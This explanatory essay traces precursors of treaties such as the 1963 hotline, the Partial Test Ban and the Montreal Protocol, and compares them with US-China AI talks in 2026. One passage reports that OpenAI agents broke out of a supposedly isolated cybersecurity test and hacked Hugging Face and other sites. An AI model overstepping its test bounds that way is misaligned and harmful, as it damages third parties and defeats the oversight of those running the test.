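# What came before arms control and environmental treaties, and what to watch for with AI

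## What counts as a precursor of a treaty

A precursor of a treaty is an observable development that came before the agreement and might have led people at the time to think it was becoming more likely, whether or not it caused the agreement. Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states develop, keep or use, and environmental treaties place similar limits on pollution that crosses borders. Both tend to follow a long series of precursors. Before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, scientists from the two countries had spent years discussing missile defence, American satellites had made it possible to count Soviet launchers, and the US government had set up an agency to prepare and conduct negotiations. Before governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, they had signed a convention that required no cuts.

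People who hope for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI), especially on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), often look to this history for guidance. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre use it to recommend regular dialogue between rivals, shared norms for military AI and modest early agreements. They think these steps may make later arms control more likely but do not guarantee it. Their advice assumes that the early steps help bring about the later agreement. That may be true, but a step can also precede a treaty for other reasons.

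### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty begins as a proposal. Private citizens and scientists suggest many treaties, but for dating purposes a proposal becomes serious when a government puts it to other governments. The next step is a mandate, the decision that authorises negotiators to bargain over a defined subject. Each government must settle its own instructions, and in a multilateral body the members must also agree on what the talks are about. This can take more effort than the talks. Howard Raiffa, in the collection *International Negotiation*, estimated that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated for the United States with Panama over the canal, spent probably 95 percent of his effort on disagreements inside the American government.

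Negotiation ends with an agreed text. By signing it, a government declares its support and undertakes not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but in most cases it does not accept the specific obligations until ratification. This is the formal act of consent, which in the United States needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A treaty usually enters into force, and so starts to bind its parties, after a minimum number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications and took effect only in April 1997. The 1963 hotline agreement, a short memorandum, took effect on the day it was signed. Some treaties are signed but never enter into force, such as SALT II, a second set of missile limits that American and Soviet leaders signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. Signature is the most useful event to forecast from precursors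 because it is when rival governments reach a deal, while the later steps depend more on domestic politics.

An agreement need not be a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and they cite the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts missile exports. They argue that states comply mainly because they expect rivals to respond in kind if they violate an agreement.

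Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Methods range from on-site inspections to national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring equipment, chiefly satellites, that it can use without entering the other's territory. A confidence-building measure is a small agreed step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting weapons. Bonin's study of nuclear-armed rivals, *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016), treats such measures as one kind of outcome, distinct from agreements that cap arsenals and from agreements that reduce them.

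Other agreements mainly commit their parties to further work. A framework convention sets aims, institutions and reporting duties, and leaves binding limits to protocols, which are later treaties under the convention. Arms control has a looser version of this arrangement. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith" (Johnson 2013, *Arms Control Disarmament Diplomacy*), but sets no numerical target.

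### Causes, stages and by-products

A precursor has a date, and people could observe it at the time. It can relate to the agreement in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

A precursor may be a cause, meaning that it changes what states want or can do, and that without it the agreement would have come later or not at all. Reconnaissance satellites are a plausible example, because they let each superpower check missile limits without inspections that the other would have refused. Causes are hard to establish even for treaties that historians have studied for decades. Most accounts of Cold War arms control stress a shared wish for strategic stability, a situation in which neither side has reason to strike first. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that this wish cannot explain why the negotiations began or the course they took. He sees arms control as one tool in a wider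 effort to prevent war, by which both superpowers meant to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If Cameron is right, an observer in the 1960s who watched only the missile balance would have missed much of the motive.

A development may instead be an early stage of the negotiation itself. Governments appoint delegations, exchange drafts and agree on a venue before they sign any negotiated treaty, so these events precede it trivially. An observer can infer from them that talks are under way, but by then part of what the observer wanted to forecast has already happened. A rough test is whether the event would have made sense if no one had been considering a treaty. A conference of seismologists would pass this test, unlike the opening session of a test-ban conference. Trial inspections during long-running talks fall somewhere in between.

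Finally, a precursor may be a by-product of better relations. Two rivals that come to fear each other less may, for that reason, invite each other's scientists, tone down their military exercises and sign a treaty. The scientific visits would have helped observers at the time predict the treaty, but someone who tries to bring about a new treaty by arranging similar visits between hostile states might achieve nothing.

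*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) finds that agreements do not reliably cluster in periods of good relations, as they should if every precursor were a by-product of this kind. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I in 1972 and the Moscow Treaty in 2002 during relaxed periods, and some agreements between India and Pakistan also came during relative calm, but Egel and Vaynman place the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in a period of tension. They conclude that there is no perfect moment for arms control, and that states need trust less than they need to judge that the other side sees benefits in a deal.

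Egel and Vaynman's 1987 example is stronger evidence that talks can start when relations are bad than that they can succeed then. The missile talks opened in a hostile period and broke down in 1983, and the two leaders signed only after relations had begun to improve under Mikhail Gorbachev. Egel and Vaynman also note that in the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership changed its view of how much military secrecy it needed. Bonin offers firmer examples. Discussions of a limited test ban continued through the Berlin and Cuban crises, and SALT began during the Vietnam War, while both superpowers were enlarging their arsenals. Better relations therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may account for particular signals.

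### Conditions: whether states want a limit and can make it work

A condition is a lasting circumstance that makes agreement possible, such as rough equality of forces. Unlike a precursor, it has no single date. Lamberth and Scharre group the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility, and argue that success becomes more likely as both increase.

Desirability depends on how a state weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. The two authors note that nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute the difference to military and political value, and infer that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not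 especially valuable.

Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it, whether they can verify one another's compliance, and how many states must take part. Simple bans are clearer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Complying is difficult when a state can break the rule by accident, and Lamberth and Scharre give an example from the Second World War. Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft flew off course and bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

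The hardest choice is often about verification, because the openness that reassures one party may expose the other. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Egel and Vaynman point out that states can fail to resolve this trade-off even when both would gain from the limit. The number of parties was unusually favourable during the Cold War, since two governments could settle most questions between them.

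The scheme is weaker on desirability, because military value is hard to measure in advance. It can easily be inferred from the outcome instead, so that a weapon counts as valuable because states refused to give it up. SALT I also fits awkwardly, since it covered the weapons each side valued most. Lamberth and Scharre could reply that high feasibility made up for low desirability, because the superpower treaties needed only two parties and restricted what states built in peacetime, when compliance is easier than in war.

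Many precursors are visible signs that one of the conditions for a treaty has changed, as the first successful reconnaissance satellites were for verification. Such an event is much weaker evidence that a treaty is coming when the other conditions are absent. Bonin observes that India and Pakistan have made only halting progress on confidence-building measures, even though they have rough parity in nuclear capability and clear diplomatic and economic reasons to slow their competition.

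### Prenegotiation and ripeness

Researchers use the term "prenegotiation" for the period between lasting conditions and formal talks. Harold Saunders, writing in the same collection as Raiffa, described it from his experience as an American diplomat in the Arab-Israeli conflict. He argued that bargaining around a table is only the last stage of a longer process, and that persuading the parties to commit to a negotiated settlement is often harder than reaching one.

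Saunders's process starts with defining the problem. The parties need not agree on a remedy, but their definitions must overlap enough that they are discussing the same problem. Then they must commit to negotiating, which in his account depends on their judging that the present situation no longer serves their interests, that a settlement they could live with exists, and that the balance of forces permits a fair one. Next they arrange the talks, and finally they hold them. Saunders recalled the 1974 shuttle diplomacy between Israel and Syria, in which Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, spent more than a week on the principles of a settlement before showing the parties any text or map. Kissinger feared that they would otherwise argue over wording instead of substance.

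William Ury, a negotiation scholar, objected in the same volume to the demand for a common definition of the problem. In his view, Egypt and Israel made peace precisely because Egypt saw the problem as one of sovereignty and Israel saw it as one of security, so each could get what it cared about most. A joint statement of the problem may therefore be a good sign, but its absence does not rule out a deal.

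Scholars also disagree about where prenegotiation ends. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein treats it as a process separate from negotiation that sets broad boundaries and identifies the participants, according to a summary on E-International Relations, a website for students of international relations. The website reasonably objects that these tasks are hard to tell apart from negotiation as a whole. Precursors present the same difficulty because some are plainly preparatory but others overlap with the talks.

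William Zartman's theory of "ripeness" holds that parties to a conflict begin serious negotiations only when they perceive both a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out (*Ripeness*, 2000). In a mutually hurting stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock is painful to both, though not necessarily equally. The parties see a way out when they sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the opponent is also willing to look for one. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe can sharpen the sense of stalemate, but the theory does not require one. Ripeness is necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin, because someone must still act on the opportunity.

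Critics have called the idea of ripeness circular, since it explains nothing if analysts call a moment ripe because negotiations followed. Zartman replies that the components of ripeness can be found independently of the result, in leaders' statements of pain and deadlock, in casualty and cost figures, and in expressions of belief that a deal is possible. This answers the charge of circularity, but ripeness is still hard to identify in practice because the decisive element is perception. Zartman concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will appear. His own material includes a case in which two experienced diplomats disagreed about the same moment. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and reported that the parties to the Yugoslav conflict did not yet feel enough urgency for a serious dialogue. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated an end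 to the war in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading, though he had the benefit of hindsight.

Zartman writes that pressure can also backfire, because some parties take added pain as justification for further resistance, as he believes Iran did during the American hostage crisis. The theory is harder to apply to treaties than to wars, where it originated and where stalemate kills people. An arms race can be expensive without being unbearable, and states negotiating over a pollutant may have no enemy to be deadlocked with. The idea of a near-catastrophe applies most readily to treaties, as does the advice to look for evidence that leaders on both sides believe a deal is available.

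### Six agreements and their dates

Most of the historical evidence on precursors comes from six agreements. The 1963 hotline agreement set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each banned an entire class of weapon. SALT I limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the table, "first serious proposal" means the first time a government put the measure, or a recognisable forerunner of it, to other governments. The last column counts calendar years from that proposal to signature.

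| Agreement | First serious proposal | Start of formal talks | Signature | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1962 (United States and Soviet Union) | 1963 | June 1963 | 1 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 (India) | 1958 | August 1963 | 9 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 (Britain) | 1969 | April 1972 | 4 |
| SALT I | 1964 (United States) | 1969 | May 1972 | 8 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 (Nordic states) | 1986 | September 1987 | 4 |
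| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 (Soviet Union and allies) | 1980 | January 1993 | 24 |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. Talks on the convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol opened in 1982, for instance, and the Soviet draft of 1969 covered biological as well as chemical weapons. On the dates used here, the six intervals add up to 50 years, and 25 of those years passed before formal talks began. That agrees with Saunders's view that much of the work comes before negotiations start. An observer who waited for formal talks to open would have missed about half of the time in which a warning was possible.

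All six, however, are successes, and successes alone cannot show which precursors are informative. Each agreement followed a serious proposal, but so did a great many negotiations that failed, and a signal that appears as often before failure as before success does not help predict either. Lamberth and Scharre describe arms control as the exception when states compete over weapons, and count more than 15 meetings of the leading military powers on the subject between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. Identifying informative precursors therefore also requires studying cases without agreements. Bonin compares periods from 1949 onwards in which pairs of nuclear-armed rivals accepted mutual limits with periods in which they did not. Washington and Moscow kept up an arms control dialogue through several dangerous confrontations, whereas the United States and China had held very little official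 discussion of nuclear restraint by the time he wrote. A history of only the first pair would make agreement between nuclear rivals look far more normal than it has been.

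## Crises and the 1963 hotline

The 1963 hotline is the clearest case of an arms control agreement that followed a crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than eight months later they agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* calls this the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries. But officials, academics and a magazine editor had already been proposing a link for years, and both governments had put versions of it in writing before the missiles reached Cuba.

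### Early proposals, 1954 to 1962

The idea of a hotline grew out of worries about surprise attack and accidental war. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and in 1958 experts from ten countries met in Geneva for a Surprise Attack Conference. They reached no agreement because the Western delegations wanted to study ways of observing weapons, while the Soviet side also wanted to discuss reducing forces. According to Miller, someone had proposed a direct link as early as 1958, without success.

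Several people pressed for a hotline. One was Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked on nuclear war policy for the US Defense Department. He credited *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller about an unauthorised nuclear attack, with making governments more aware of the need. Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, argued for it within the government. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, lobbied both candidates in the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, and approached the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, when Khrushchev visited the United States.

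Objections from officials in the State Department, the US military and the Kremlin delayed the link. They may have objected partly because, as Miller notes, a private line between leaders bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the armed forces uninformed for a time. Some also objected on political grounds, and this continued after the agreement. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that Kennedy had opened a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend".

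By 1962 the idea had nevertheless entered official documents. In April the United States included rapid communications between heads of government in its outline of a treaty on general disarmament, and in July the Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft. Because both drafts also called for dismantling almost all national armed forces, neither they nor the communications link had much chance of being adopted.

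### From the Cuban crisis to the signature

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, official diplomatic messages typically took six hours to deliver. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement, which ran to about 3,000 words. Before they had finished drafting a reply, a tougher message arrived in which Khrushchev demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers had to decide which letter reflected Soviet intentions. The two sides also passed messages through unofficial intermediaries, including a television correspondent, because that was quicker.

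On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, then the main negotiating body in Geneva. As Miller recounts, the paper warned that in a crisis one government could misjudge a sudden military change and respond quickly and out of all proportion. The proposed remedies included a direct link, observation posts, exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large military movements. The United States was willing to agree on any of them separately.

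The Soviet Union agreed to the hotline on 5 April 1963. Negotiators in Geneva took eleven weeks to settle the details, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June. The hotline began operating on 30 August.

Teleprinters in Washington and Moscow exchanged written messages over a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The designers left out voice calls because a listener might misinterpret speech. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated the message. The machines encrypted messages with one-time pads, random keys that operators used once and then discarded. Each country delivered the key tapes for its own messages through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive encryption methods to the other.

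### How the crisis helped

The Cuban crisis exposed a specific problem, slow communication, and made an existing proposal for a direct link urgent. Other crises had not had this effect. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in October 1961, but no hotline followed, even though the idea was at least three years old.

The hotline also required little from either side. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and there was almost nothing to verify, since each could tell whether the other's messages were arriving. The working paper's other proposals show how much this mattered. Observation posts would have placed foreign observers at ports, railway junctions and air bases, and advance notice would have revealed military plans. The same government proposed these measures after the same crisis to address the same danger, yet the Soviet Union accepted only the hotline.

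The crisis probably explains the timing of the hotline better than the idea for it. Both governments had already accepted the principle of a direct link in their 1962 drafts, and they might eventually have agreed on one without the crisis. But before Cuba, each had tied the link to an enormous disarmament plan. After Cuba, the United States offered it separately, and the Soviet Union accepted within four months. This timing fits Zartman's point about narrowly avoided catastrophes.

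This may suggest that a crisis makes some agreements much more likely than others. The most likely are measures that officials have already drafted, that fix a problem the crisis revealed, and that require no inspections. These may not be the measures that would reduce the danger most.

### What hotlines have foretold

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, 46 days after the hotline memorandum. Anyone who saw the hotline as a sign of further agreements would have been right, but it did little to bring about the treaty. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis, which led to the hotline, had also pushed the American and Soviet governments towards a deal.

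The next agreement that clearly built on the hotline came eight years later, on 30 September 1971, when the two governments agreed to add satellite links to the line. On the same day they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, which had come out of the SALT talks. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could lead to nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Until then they had agreed only to use the line in emergencies, and the 1963 memorandum left the leaders to decide what counted as one.

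The Soviet Union also set up hotlines with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967, and reached agreements on nuclear accidents with them in 1976 and 1977. India and Pakistan set up a nuclear hotline in 2004 and signed an accidents agreement in 2007. None of these pairs went on to negotiate a bilateral limit on weapons. The cases are few, and the agreements came years after the hotlines, so the hotlines may have had little to do with them. Still, the cases suggest that a hotline is a better sign of further confidence-building measures than of arms limits.

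The record between the United States and China is even weaker. Miller lists a hotline from 1998. In November 2007 the two countries agreed to add a line between their defence ministries, which opened in April 2008. They later promised to notify each other of major military activities, but the line led to no limits on arms. It has also sometimes failed when needed. A call to Beijing goes first to a telecommunications office in the leadership compound, which can decide whether to pass it on, and China has twice cut the line for long periods in protest at American actions. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, complained in 2021 that the few times the Americans had called, the phone had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, during a dispute over a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

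The Moscow line has a better record, though a mixed one. It has let leaders communicate quickly, but they have used it to make threats as well as to negotiate. According to Miller, American and Soviet leaders exchanged twenty messages during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war while they worked towards a ceasefire. In some of them the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Jimmy Carter later claimed to have used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

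### The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The two governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced any plan to do otherwise, but it was the first understanding on military AI between the two countries' leaders.

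Events in 2026 gave them more reason to talk. In the spring, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, raised alarm about how much hacking AI systems could do without human help. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI, another American company, broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incidents.

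The two governments returned to AI in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, which is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva. Before President Donald Trump received Xi in Washington, US officials announced plans for an incident line. When the summit ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it had produced no formal AI agreement, but the list of outcomes that the White House released late that night included one.

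China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both. In each, the governments agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House maintained both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This seemingly minor difference shows that the two governments issued parallel announcements and did not sign a common text.

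Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. This was still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times article, asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash.

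Chinese negotiators had apparently left these questions for November because they ran short of time in September. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* attributes this to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. According to the account, the two sides still had to agree on how to grade risks, including how to define a serious loss of control over a model. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The American agenda only partly overlapped with this. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to warn of serious incidents.

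No available report confirms that the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still referred to the exchange as planned for that month. All the reports describe the meeting as upcoming, and none gives an agreed threshold for alerts.

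### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records him giving more than one version of the agreement in that interview. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even in choosing a single target, while a general could satisfy the second by approving a whole campaign and leaving the rest to machines.

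No written statement makes clear which he meant. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in anything the two governments released after the talks. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could refer to weapons, but it could equally be a general remark about safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

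If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima one, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. It is also much less firm, because both governments published the Lima commitment, whereas the only evidence for the Shenzhen one is an American official's description in a television interview. China can disown it without breaking a public promise.

Conventional military talks were moving slowly in the same months. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, and officials met in Washington in early November to discuss it. But a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries was still unfinished in early December, partly because members of the US administration disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US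 is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement about AI incidents is unlikely to be easier to finish than one about ships and aircraft, for which officials have decades of precedent.

### The two channels compared

Journalists and commentators have likened the AI channel to the Cold War hotline. The table compares the two as of early December 2026.

| Point of comparison | 1963 hotline | AI incident channel |
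|---|---|---|
| Event beforehand | Near-war between the two governments | Attack by one American company's agents on another company |
| Time from event to announcement or signature | Just under eight months | About ten weeks |
| Form of agreement | Signed memorandum with technical details | Separate announcements by each government |
| When to use it | In an emergency, with no further definition until 1971 | After an "incident", with no public definition |
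| Users | Heads of government | Not public |
| Start of operation | Ten weeks after signature | No public date |
| Inspection | None | None announced |

The September announcements of the AI channel resemble the Soviet acceptance of April 1963 more than the June memorandum, because the parties had agreed on the principle but still had to settle the details. The announcements therefore do not show that the AI channel came together faster than the hotline. Settling the details took eleven weeks in 1963. At the same pace, Washington and Beijing would have signed a detailed text around 10 December 2026 and opened the channel in February 2027, so the lack of a signed text in early December was not yet a sign of failure.

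The missing definition of an incident also has a precedent, since the Moscow line worked for eight years without one. But the leaders at each end would usually know when they faced a nuclear emergency, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a company without any government noticing. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A faster line could fix the delays of 1962, when messages took hours to arrive, but during that week in July the US government would have had little to tell Beijing over any line. For an AI channel to be useful, companies would have to detect incidents and report them to their governments quickly, so it would depend more on domestic rules than the hotline did.

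The Chinese agenda is more ambitious than the 1963 agreement. Time limits for reporting, required information and consequences for failing to report would go beyond even the 1971 accidents agreement. A government that reported a serious failure in one of its companies' models might also disclose how the model worked or how to attack it, whereas the operators of the Moscow line could keep even their encryption methods secret. The AI channel will be as cheap and unintrusive as the hotline only if its duties stay modest.

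A bigger difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both faced the prospect of a nuclear war that neither wanted, and each knew that the other had faced it too. The United States and China have had no such experience with AI. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article on the talks, described a hypothetical crisis in which AI agents get into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, and it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. The incidents of 2026 alarmed people in both countries but did not bring the two governments into confrontation.

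Frequent summits, rather than the incidents, may be the main reason for the channel. Trump and Xi had met three times by the end of November and were about to meet a fourth, and leaders who meet so often need things to announce. If so, the channel is largely a by-product of better relations and might not outlast them, as the interruptions to the defence line suggest. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Frequent summits could help form one, but the commerce and defence disputes that continued throughout the autumn could break it.

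Few people expect the channel to lead soon to limits on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead, which gives Trump little reason to accept a limit. VOA reported from the Shenzhen summit that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The history of hotlines supports Chan's caution, giving more reason to expect rules on when to send an alert, perhaps years later, than restrictions on what either country may build.

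## Scientific exchange before the test ban and the ABM Treaty

In 1957, six years before the hotline connected their leaders, American and Soviet scientists discussed arms control in person at the first Pugwash conference, an East-West meeting named after the Canadian village where it was held. In 1958, governments also sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. A smaller offshoot of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, first met in 1964. The Pugwash and Geneva meetings began before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and all three contacts came before the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the part of SALT I that limited defences against missiles, though it is harder to say how much they helped.

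### How expert contact can lead to agreement

If scientists from both sides accept the same measurements, diplomats can debate how much cheating to tolerate without also debating whether they could detect it. Scientists may also come to agree about the danger, which can lead their governments to see a weapon as a shared problem. Scientists who advise their own leaders can bring home ideas that those leaders would dismiss if they came from a rival's diplomats.

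Political scientists call a network of experts that works this way an epistemic community. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Haas (1992) defined it as a network whose members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. In his account, governments turn to these experts when a problem is so complex that they are unsure of their own interests. The experts explain the causes, propose policies and identify points on which negotiators might agree. Their influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create.

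Emanuel Adler, writing about the ABM Treaty in the same journal issue, put more weight on experts within one country. In his account, American specialists developed a theory of arms control at home, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the theory then spread to the Soviet Union. Some of these specialists met around 1960 in a Harvard-MIT seminar whose participants included Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, the engineer Jerome Wiesner and the chemist Paul Doty. Adler's account suggests looking first for a doctrine that one government has adopted, and only later for agreement among experts in different countries.

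Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research behind these accounts concerns groups of scientists and examines single cases. Researchers are more likely to pick a case in which governments listened to experts, so the literature probably overstates how much influence experts usually have.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

From 1946 to 1957 the United States wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and settle the controls later. By 1957 both governments saw a ban on nuclear tests as a manageable first step, but President Dwight Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev at first called technical talks a delaying tactic. He accepted them in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early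 Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

Experts from eight countries, four from each side, held 30 sessions in Geneva that July and August. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that the experts would treat detection as a purely scientific matter and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. But politics had influenced the choice of American delegates. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, another delegate moderately favoured it, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral.

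To decide whether a control system could detect violations, the experts examined the signals that a nuclear explosion produces. Sound waves travel far through air and water, but meteors and volcanic eruptions can produce similar signals. Radioactive debris is better proof. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could pick up fallout from a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) in the lower atmosphere within 5 to 20 days, but would often misjudge the explosion's location. The experts therefore recommended combining several methods.

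Underground explosions were the hardest to identify, because the instruments that record them also record earthquakes. The experts recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, as the N.Z. Press Association reported at the time in *Geneva Report*. They estimated that even with this network, 20 to 100 earthquakes on land each year would look the same as deep underground explosions of about five kilotons, according to their report as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would visit the sites of these doubtful events. Five kilotons became the working threshold for detecting underground tests.

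This threshold rested on very little evidence. The experts had seismic measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. They still agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible, within limits they listed. Diplomats opened formal negotiations on a test ban on 31 October 1958, about ten weeks after the experts finished.

Eisenhower had made the conference a condition of political talks, so it was an early stage of the negotiation. It was a good sign that talks would begin, but the treaty was still five years away. The failure of the Surprise Attack Conference later that year shows that bringing experts together was not enough even to start talks. The test ban experts had the advantage of a narrow question they could answer with instruments.

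### The 1959 dispute and the treaty's way out

The agreement on detection lasted less than five months. The United States' Hardtack II tests in October 1958 included seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic signals. In January 1959 American negotiators presented a preliminary analysis suggesting that small underground tests would be considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November they sent scientists to a second technical meeting.

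Much of the dispute concerned the relation between the size of an explosion and the strength of its signal. Seismologists measure signal strength as magnitude, on a logarithmic scale. Where *M* is the magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons, the two delegations fitted different formulas to the tests:

- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The Soviet scientists had left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. For a 22-kiloton explosion, the size of an American test called Blanca, the two sides' formulas give almost the same magnitude, about 5.0 and 5.1. For a one-kiloton explosion they give 3.65 and 4.2. The two sides disagreed most about small explosions, which a government would most likely try to hide.

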